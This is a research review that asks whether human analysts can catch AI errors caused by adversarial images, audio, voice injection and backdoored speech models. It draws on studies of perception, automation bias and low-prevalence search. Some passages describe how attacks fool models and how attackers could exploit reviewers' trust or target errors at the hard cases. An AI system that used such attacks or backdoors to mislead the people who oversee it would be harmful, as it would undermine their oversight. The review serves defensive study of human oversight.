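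This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people see through adversarial inputs. The alterations were much smaller than the usual difference between two natural photographs, yet most people no longer reported the original animal. Arguably, the altered picture does contain the new animal, faintly drawn, and people were right to report it. That matters for a theory of vision, but an analyst needs to know what was on the ground. The result has practical limits, because eight-tenths of a second is still a glance and the alterations were edits to the picture file itself. An opponent would need access to the imagery, or some way to get the same effect from a painted object seen under changing light.

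The result also matters for how agencies defend their software. Hardening a model reduces its errors under attack, but an alteration strong enough to fool a hardened model is more likely to fool the analyst too, so her review may lose some of the independence from the model that makes it useful. Veerabadran and colleagues found something similar when they compared two model designs. When asked, for example, which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, participants favoured alterations made with self-attention models, the design behind most large models today, over those made with older convolutional models. Both results involve everyday pictures, so it is uncertain how much independence would be lost with overhead imagery.

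### Guessing the machine's wrong answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out how a fooled model has labeled an image. They ran eight online experiments, most with 200 people, and set no time limit. Participants usually had to "think like a machine" and pick the label that a model had given to a picture. Some pictures were meaningless patterns that a model had confidently labeled as a bagel or a pinwheel. Others showed real objects, such as an orange with a surface texture that made a model label it a power drill. With two labels to choose from, participants picked the model's label for the meaningless patterns 74% of the time.

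Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement in the harder versions. Average agreement was 73% for photographs with a small altered patch in a corner and 60% for solid objects with an altered texture, where guessing would give 50%. When participants had 48 labels to choose from, agreement was about 10%, against 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people in those experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. Agreement was 50% when the wrong options were random, but 28.5% when they shared the picture's obvious colours or shapes, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that people were making educated guesses from superficial features.

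The two papers disagree mainly about how much human vision resembles machine vision, but they share a finding that is useful for an analyst: a wrong label often has some visible basis. This could help her detect tampering, for example when she sees a patch that looks like a tiny milk can in the corner of a photograph of a train. It could also make a false label easier to accept. Zhou and Firestone remark that some of the pictures "make sense" once one knows the machine's label, and the analyst normally reads the label before forming her own view.

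Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between what something looks like and what people think it is, which explains why such errors usually look absurd to people. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, whereas the models in these experiments had to pick whichever label fitted best. Someone who guesses "power drill" for the orange still knows that it is an orange. Recognising the real object therefore protects a reviewer, but if she can make out only a grey oblong beside a shed, she may well accept a label that fits its outline.

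### What listeners hear

In two studies, altered audio that fooled speech-recognition systems had little effect on human listeners. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), 22 listeners with headphones in a soundproof room typed out spoken sentences, replaying them as often as they liked. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in altered ones that the speech-recognition system transcribed as a different text chosen by the attacker. None of them picked up the hidden text. Both error rates were high because the sentences were difficult newspaper prose and none of the listeners was a native English speaker. *SirenAttack* (2019) reports similar results for single words. Listeners correctly identified 92% of the altered words and 93.5% of the unaltered ones, and never heard the word the attacker wanted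 the machine to recognize.

A linguist who listens to an altered call should therefore hear what the speakers said, and can correct the transcript if she compares it with the recording. It is less certain that she would realise someone had tampered with the recording. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, depending on the clip. Nobody heard the attacker's phrase unprompted, and only 4% picked it out from a list. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), 83% of listeners heard noise in recordings altered to survive playback in a room, compared with 6% for clean recordings. Noise is unlikely to be as revealing on an intercepted call, where a bad line is normal.

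*GhostWord* (2026) describes a newer attack that is harder to hear. It uses a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted in a speech-recognition model so that a particular disturbance in the sound causes an error. Twenty people listened to 50 altered clips and had to choose the disturbed word from three candidates or answer "None". They were right 42.4% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. If they guessed evenly whenever they were unsure, they actually located the word in about 23% of cases. A working analyst might do worse, because these listeners knew to listen for a disturbance. Every clip was altered, so the test did not measure how often people would suspect a clean word. About 95% of the responses rated the word as clear or understandable, so a listener could still correct the transcript without noticing the disturbance.

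#### A voice added to a video

Plain speech can mislead models that take in pictures and sound together. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) took videos, added a voice stating a wrong answer at different volumes, and measured how often Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave that answer when asked about the video. Separately, 16 people watched other videos with added voices and reported what they noticed.

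| Volume of the added voice | Ratings that reported a voice | Ratings that understood at least some words | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 13.6% | 21.9% |
| 0.1 | 34.8% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 34.8% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% |

The model gave the attacker's answer 18.3% of the time even with the voice muted, so the faintest voice in the table added less than 4 percentage points. A voice that people missed about two times in three added about 7 points, and the loudest added 36 but was impossible to miss. In this attack, making the voice harder to notice removed most of its effect, which helps a reviewer who plays the video with the sound on. The human figures are rough because the 180 ratings work out to only about 23 per volume. A 7-point gain may also be enough for an attacker who can repeat the attack on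 thousands of videos.

#### Noise that a machine hears as speech

Some adversarial audio clips sound like noise to people, but machines transcribe them as words. Earlier researchers had reported that nobody could transcribe such clips. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, thought transcription was too hard a test and gave people easier ones in five online experiments with 100 participants each. People correctly chose which of two clips contained speech 70.6% of the time, and correctly judged whether a single clip contained speech 62.2% of the time. They chose the correct missing last word of a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in each case.

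An analyst might therefore sense that a noisy recording contains speech without being able to tell what is being said. This helps her if she takes it as a reason for suspicion, but it is dangerous if she has already read the transcript. Lepori and Firestone point out that people more easily hear garbled speech as what they expect, so an analyst who has just read an order to attack may hear it in the noise and believe she has confirmed it.

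#### Software that cleans the sound

An analyst may think a recording is raw when software has already removed background noise from it. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) made four noise-removal models turn clear speech into gibberish by adding noise that audio and multimedia experts generally could not hear. In a transcription test of three of the models, the experts could not understand the output.

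The attack required full access to the model, worked best when designed for a single utterance, and did not carry over to other models. Attempts to make a model produce a chosen sentence could score well on automatic measures without sounding like that sentence. The danger shown so far is that a message is lost, not that it is replaced with another. An analyst who hears gibberish at least knows that something is wrong and can go back to the original, if it was kept and triage has not already discarded the call as unintelligible.

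### Knowing when the AI is wrong

An analyst who cannot check everything has to guess where the software is likely to fail. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* by asking 160 people to predict which of two labels a model had given to a picture. When the model was wrong, the options were its wrong label and the true one. The 89 pictures included ordinary photographs that the model labelled correctly, ordinary photographs that it mislabelled, and "natural adversarial" photographs, which are pictures that a person recognises but models confidently mislabel, even though no attacker has altered them.

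Some participants had no help. Others saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the model, or example pictures from the two categories, or both. The regression that Folke and colleagues published implies roughly these rates of correct prediction for a typical participant:

| Help | AI wrong on a natural adversarial picture | AI right on an ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
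| None | 26% | 97% |
| Examples | 35% | 88% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 95% |
| Both | 47% | 88% |

Without help, people were much worse at predicting the AI's errors than the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because they assumed that the model would give the same answer they would. Saliency maps, the best aid, only raised their accuracy to the level of guessing, and every aid made them somewhat worse at predicting the AI's correct answers.

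Wrongly suspecting correct outputs matters more in practice than in the experiment, where the AI was wrong on about two-thirds of the pictures. If software made 10 errors of this kind in 1,000 images and people predicted them as they did in the experiment, then without help they would expect about 3 of the 10 errors and wrongly suspect about 27 of the 990 correct outputs. With saliency maps, they would expect 5 errors and wrongly suspect 53 correct outputs. With examples, they would expect 4 errors and wrongly suspect 115 correct outputs. Finding two more errors with saliency maps, at the expense of 26 more false suspicions, is worthwhile if a second look takes a minute, but not if each takes a linguist an hour.

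The participants did not see the model's answer, so none of these percentages is a conditional catch rate. An analyst usually does see the answer, and can reject the label "breastplate" on a picture of an accordion without having predicted it. The experiment is more relevant to choosing which outputs to check, or to suspecting that the software has overlooked something. People who assume that the software sees what they see are likely to check the wrong outputs.

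Unfamiliarity is not a dependable warning to reviewers that an AI may be wrong, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) gave people AI predictions for cases unlike those in the model's training data, such as young defendants for a model trained on older ones. When the task was to predict reoffending, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions in unfamiliar cases than in familiar ones. When it was to infer someone's profession from a short biography, they agreed with the AI more often in unfamiliar cases. Interactive tools for exploring the predictions did not improve performance, although some groups found the AI's help more useful with them. An opponent can also make an altered input look routine. Attackers may also target the reviewer's trust in the software,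 which *Position* explores with simulations rather than human participants.

### Time and access to the raw input

An analyst who has the photograph and plenty of time should usually recognise a clear object, even if the software mislabels it. Faint alterations tuned to ordinary models added very little to human error, so how often she catches the software's mistakes probably depends much more on how clear the scene is and how readily she overrules a label. The picture experiments did not measure how often people catch such mistakes, because none of them showed people an altered picture with the AI's wrong label and asked them to correct it. Research on automation bias comes closer to that situation. A linguist with the original recording has similar prospects, as long as she listens before she reads the transcript. Neither can rely on her own perception if an opponent has used alterations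 that also mislead people, or has supplied an image generated entirely by AI, which contains no true object to recognise.

A few seconds is much longer than people had to view the images in these experiments. Elsayed and colleagues showed them for a sixteenth of a second, and Gaziv and colleagues for at most eight-tenths. An analyst with 15 seconds for an image can recognise a vehicle she looks at, but she may not look at every vehicle. The experimental images generally showed one main object, while a satellite image may contain dozens of vehicles and sheds. Haste probably does more harm by leaving parts of the image unexamined than by making her more likely to misperceive what she looks at. A linguist cannot listen to a four-minute call in 15 seconds, so one in a hurry has to rely on the transcript.

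Differences between human and machine perception do not help someone who sees only the AI's output. The listeners in the soundproof room could ignore the attacker's text because they heard the recording, but a reader of the transcript would have had only the attacker's text. Any analyst would have questioned the absurd texts, such as an announcement by a space invader. But an opponent would choose something ordinary, such as a changed meeting place, which would give the analyst no reason to ask for the recording.

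## Experiments on following wrong advice from a machine

The experiments with altered pictures and recordings tested what people perceive unaided. An analyst at work usually also sees the software's answer. If she accepts a wrong answer, she makes an error of commission. Researchers measure these errors by asking people for a judgement, giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they end up agreeing with the wrong advice.

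In the four main experiments below, the researchers made the advice wrong without regard to how hard the item was. They did not attack an AI model or recruit serving analysts in any of the studies. However, the experiments show how readily people give up their own judgement, which the perception experiments could not.

### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran by far the largest of these experiments. They surveyed 9,000 adults, a thousand each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, going by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned each time whether they had been right.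 Ten test rounds followed, with these steps:

1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.
2. A "team member" then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. The text described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.
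3. The participant saw a reminder of her first answer and could keep it or change it.

In some rounds no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed know when to check.

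A changed answer could be an improvement, since much of the advice was right, so a low rate of change could come from good judgement or from stubbornness. One further result suggests good judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made on an AI's advice were correct if they had little AI background, compared with nearly 70% if they had a lot.

People who had correctly identified none of the five practice aircraft changed their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five. The best performers also followed a well-tested AI more often than one still in testing (20% against 16%), while the weakest showed no such difference.

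Most participants were not good at the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching may be weak evidence of how analysts who can read an image would respond to advice.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. They counted a switch to wrong advice as automation bias and a failure to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion.

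| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because they count every easier round with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a model only to the 870 rounds with wrong advice and complete data, adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The figures that matter for a backstop are this model's predictions that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

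Even 8.3% understates the share of AI errors that would get past a cadet, because it counts only cadets who changed their answer to match the AI and leaves out those who had already made the same mistake. If first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets had already made the same mistake in about 23% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and they switched to its wrong answer in another 8%. Roughly 31% of the AI's errors would then survive, for a conditional catch rate of about 69%. The same estimate for civilians gives a catch rate of only about 34%. The true rates may well have been lower, because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not. On these numbers, about a quarter of the errors that got past the cadets were due to deference to the AI, and the rest were due to the cadets misreading the aircraft themselves.

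The high figures for rejecting correct advice are probably poor evidence of distrust. Cadets "rejected" correct advice in 44.4% of all rounds. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, they rejected it nearly nine times in ten when it was correct. But the count appears to include everyone who kept a first answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so their conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias is weak.

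The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is better supported, though it rests on only 20 wrong switches by cadets. Its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also all students at a US academy, mostly male, and took the test three years after the civilians, who came from nine countries. In the model, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. This gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, and it fits poorly with the curve in the larger survey. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft could still explain part of the gap.

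Horowitz and Kahn justified using the general public by arguing that people who identify aircraft for a living should not behave differently in such a task. The cadet results weaken that assumption. Figures from the public may overstate how often trained reviewers follow a machine's wrong advice.

### Advice on whom to strike

People followed wrong advice much more often in a simulated drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

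The robot agreed with participants half the time and disagreed the other half, regardless of the correct answer. It told them that it could process such images but was fallible, and that the decision was theirs. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike.

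| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements, and to a machine that showed its answer in a text box in 65.1%. Analysts normally receive the software's output as a plain label on a screen, which might therefore be about as persuasive as a talking robot.

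Cadets in the aircraft task followed wrong advice far less often than participants in the drone task. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, they abandoned roughly one correct answer in nine when the AI gave wrong advice. The evidence available to each group may explain much of the gap. In the drone task, the photograph that reappeared no longer contained the answer, so participants had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's advice. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the laboratory, those who later kept their answers had started at about 66, and those who changed them at about 49.

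The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, giving it 3.8 out of 5 and themselves 2.9. Deferring to the robot was fairly sensible given that belief, but the belief was mistaken, and the experiment gave participants no feedback that could correct it. Analysts may face the same problem, because an agency often learns late, or never, whether an identification was right.

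Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. It is a poor model of an analyst who can zoom in on a photograph and pull up older ones. It is somewhat closer to the situation of a commander who has only a written summary, or of someone who reads only the translation of a call.

Participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which Holbrook and colleagues attribute to reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. If analysts share this reluctance, an opponent may find it easier to make them doubt a real target than accept a false one. The reluctance would then help an opponent who disguises a launcher as a fuel truck, but it would also give some protection to civilians whom the software has mislabelled as enemies.

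### Advice shown beside the picture

In both the aircraft and the drone tasks, people made their own judgment before they saw the advice. Analysts usually see the software's boxes on the photograph before they judge it. A British experiment is closer to this. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces, half of them real, was a real photograph or an AI-made image. A card beside each face gave a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from people, which was right half of the time. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the research, and three of its scientists were among the authors.

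Participants who saw AI predictions agreed, on average, with 30.5 of the 40 correct ones and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones. Those who saw predictions presented as coming from people agreed with 30.2 and 16.7. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that participants deferred more to machines than to people.

People agreed with wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40 faces, or 45%, but the guidance did not cause all of these mistakes. In an earlier experiment with the same set of faces and no guidance, people were right 67% of the time. At that rate, they would have misjudged about 13 of the 40 faces anyway, so the wrong guidance added about 5 mistakes. Correct guidance prevented nearly 4. These effects almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 67% without guidance. As in Shi and colleagues' study, overall accuracy alone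 would have hidden the drop in how many of the AI's errors people caught.

Participants who said they had ignored the guidance agreed with it on 14 of the 40 cards where it was wrong, about as many as they would have got wrong without it. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on 20.1 of those cards, but on only about 50 of all 80. People's accounts of how much they rely on a machine are therefore rough, and an agency should be wary of measuring automation bias by asking analysts about it.

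People with warmer views of AI performed worse when they saw AI predictions. Each extra point on a five-point attitude scale was associated with a drop of 0.19 in sensitivity (d′), from an average of 0.87. The scale measured how far people disagreed with negative statements about AI, such as that it is sinister. Agreement with positive statements made no detectable difference. The researchers did not find the association among people who saw human predictions, but they did not show a reliable difference between the two groups. The finding suggests that enthusiasm for a tool is a poor reason to choose someone to review its output. However, it is only a correlation, and agencies would need to confirm it with their own staff.

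### Why trained analysts might do better

The best argument for optimism is that most of these participants had little skill at the task and no professional reason to care about it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* supports this argument.

The 2025 survey reviews earlier experiments, including seven in which specialists did tasks that matched their real work. Four found no automation bias, and three found only weak evidence of it. The clearest cases of bias came largely from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The cadets' results fit this pattern.

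The order in which a machine presents its results can mislead even experts doing their own job. Pearson and colleagues cite research on fingerprint examiners using software that ranks possible matches. The examiners made more false matches near the top of the list and missed more true ones further down.

Algorithm aversion might also protect against deception, since a reviewer who distrusts a machine will not follow it into an error. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical advice in military decisions, found that participants advised by a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. This evidence is limited because it concerns what people wrote about their reasons, and Pearson and colleagues' participants described their own reliance poorly. People may also distrust a machine's moral advice but accept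 its claim that a vehicle is a launcher. Even if aversion does protect against deception, it also makes reviewers reject correct outputs.

Caution is more useful to an agency when it depends on evidence of the machine's reliability, because reviewers should then rely on good software and check poor software. The cadets showed some of this caution. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues also report overall switching rates about twice as high as these in their summary statistics and don't explain why, so the contrast is more dependable than the levels.

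The same habit can backfire against an adversary, because an opponent who fools well-tested software benefits from users' trust in it. The cadets' caution would help only if someone told them that the software had become unreliable in that place or against that kind of target.

### What changes when an opponent chooses the errors

Participants in these experiments received wrong advice on both easy and hard items, but an opponent can concentrate errors on the hard ones. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers in response to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants yielded to the advice mainly when they were unsure. The average figures therefore probably understate the risk from such an opponent.

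An opponent's errors can also follow a pattern. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, the AI repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

In that paper's experiments, people who had worked with the biased AI kept making its mistake after the researchers took the AI away, and extended it to ambiguous items. They seemed to have learned a wrong rule from the AI. If analysts learn in the same way, an opponent who repeatedly makes software label one type of launcher as a fuel truck could eventually teach them to make the same mistake themselves. A second opinion from a colleague who uses the same software would then be a weaker check than it appears.

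The order of work also matters. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without checking readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite knowing of such evidence. The aircraft and drone tasks made everyone look before the advice arrived, so they could reveal little weak automation bias. An analyst who opens a photograph with a box already on it may accept the label after a glance. Researchers have proposed making people answer first as a remedy, so experiments that require it may understate how often analysts follow a wrong label. The aircraft and drone tasks also leave out errors of omission, because every test of the machine's influence began with advice.

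No participant in these studies faced real consequences for a wrong answer. Pearson and colleagues paid participants £5 regardless of score, and the cadets earned a small course bonus for finishing the survey. Real stakes might make analysts more careful, but they also bring stress and time pressure, so it is hard to say whether analysts would follow wrong advice more or less often.

### The effect of a good record

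The advice in all of these experiments was right only about half of the time, so it was useless as a guide. Participants had no way to know this, but they also had not seen the machine succeed thousands of times, as an analyst with good software has. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

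Part of this effect is rational, because even an unbiased analyst accepts more false alarms from software that is normally reliable. An analyst who trusts the software more than its record warrants, or who stops looking closely because it is almost always right, would accept even more. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore a doubtful guide to how a similar group would treat a tool they had used for a year and found reliable.

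Agencies face a trade-off when they adopt better software. It makes fewer ordinary errors, which usually matters more than a small loss of vigilance among reviewers. But as its errors become rarer, reviewers get less practice catching them.

### Two opposite failures in air defence

Crews of two American air-defence systems have made both kinds of mistake in combat. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Both can track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and fire without further human input. The Navy trained its crews to make the decisions themselves and warned them that the identification equipment could fail. The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode and drilled its crews to react quickly.

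In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing nearly 300 people, after overriding a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending when Aegis showed it climbing. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people, after the system misidentified the aircraft. Both cases involved ordinary errors, since no enemy had deceived either system.

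The loss of the F-18 is especially relevant because commanders had just added a human check. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado incident, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the first available launcher fired automatically. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that this order would remove the last barrier to automatic firing.

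Hawley traces the crews' trust partly to Patriot's perceived success in the 1991 Gulf War, which he says made the Army complacent. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software were central to both disasters. The two explanations are compatible. If the software gives its operators confusing or incomplete information, training them to be more sceptical will solve only part of the problem.

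The Army later taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its identifications. According to Hawley, similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when crews met situations they had not trained for. An intelligent opponent would try to create such situations.

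## Experiments on missing what the machine did not flag

An attack that hides an object gives the analyst no wrong label to accept or reject. The risk is an error of omission, which the West Point study could not measure because every round gave the cadets an aircraft to identify. Researchers have studied such errors mostly in simulated cockpits and in medicine. None of the experiments below involved an attack, and in most of them, what people missed was in front of them.

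### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail, but said the map and gauges were always right.

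The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them, though both groups had the information on the screen. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%.

Students who had the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others, because they did much better when the prompts were right (94% against 82%). A correct prompt raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and a missing one lowered it by about 38. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would lower overall accuracy once it failed to announce more than about a quarter of events, leaving aside the six with wrong prompts. An opponent who hid 40 of 100 launchers, as in the earlier example, would be well past that point.

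Students left the monitoring to the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain the misses. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44), although they said so after the flights and may have been explaining their own behaviour. Telling analysts that their software is fallible may therefore do little to make them search the images it has not flagged.

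A second experiment in Skitka's report supports that suspicion. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. Having a partner made no detectable difference, though the partner also had multiplication problems to solve. A lesson about automation bias, an order to verify every prompt, and the word "Verify" on the screen also made no detectable difference. The lesson did reduce errors of commission, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. One likely reason for the contrast is that a reminder attached to an alert cannot appear when there is no alert.

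These were students, but professional pilots make omission errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though this might reflect their character as much as anything an employer could teach.

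### Rare targets

People also overlook things simply because they seldom occur, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in 2005 by asking people to search pictures for a target, which was no harder to see when it was rare. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

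The usual explanation, given in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), is that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before they report one, and give up sooner on pictures in which they have found nothing. According to signal detection theory, the higher threshold is appropriate for a rare target. The shorter search is an additional drawback because people collect less evidence.

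Researchers have disagreed somewhat about how serious the low-prevalence effect is. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who rarely see a target start to answer too quickly, and that letting them correct hasty answers readily reduces misses. The effect would then be less serious for analysts, who can reopen an image. But a more recent paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describes the effect as stubborn and lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those who show it.

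The best test with experts took place in a working hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

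A higher threshold probably explains only part of this difference. The specialists wrongly suspected cancer in 27% of the healthy cases in the session and 20% in the clinic. If only their threshold had changed, misses would have risen from 12% in the session to about 17% in the clinic, where the actual rate was 30%. The rest of the increase could come from shorter searches, or from the many other differences between a hospital's daily work and a three-hour test. The estimate is rough because the drop in false alarms was not statistically significant.

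Real threats are rare in surveillance imagery because satellites and drones mostly record fields, roads, roofs and ordinary traffic. They are rarer still among the images that triage does not flag, since triage has already removed most of them. An analyst who opens the unflagged images therefore has good reason to expect to find nothing, even when an attack has hidden many objects among them.

How often an analyst sees a type of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used a very large set of searches from a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.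 An analyst who sees trucks and tanks every day could still overlook a kind of vehicle that she sees once a year, and opponents often most want to hide their rarest military equipment.

### Long periods of watching

Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double steps, which stood in for faint echoes on a radar screen. Within about half an hour, they were missing more of the double steps.

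*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes experiments of this type from medical screening, because a brief signal vanishes if the observer is not attending, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Both situations occur in intelligence work. Someone watching live drone video is in the position of Mackworth's observers, while someone studying a satellite photograph is closer to a radiologist. The gauges in Skitka's flights returned to normal after ten seconds, so her 41% miss rate is a better guide to monitoring a live feed than to searching a still image. It may overstate how much an analyst would miss in a photograph if she has a minute to study it.

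### Medical images with marks on some of them

Breast screening, where software marks some cancers and misses others, is the closest parallel to an analyst looking at an image with boxes on it. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes an American rule intended to limit the harm when the software leaves a cancer unmarked. Radiologists must interpret the image before they see the marks, and must not drop a finding because the software has not marked it.

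The marks help on balance with difficult cases. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* tested 19 radiologists on a set that included 31 early mammograms from women whose cancers were found only later. The software marked the right place in 16 of the 31. With its marks, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of these cases, up from 32.2% without them, but they also recalled more healthy women (23.9%, up from 16.9%). The average for all 31 cancers does not show whether the radiologists got worse at finding the unmarked ones.

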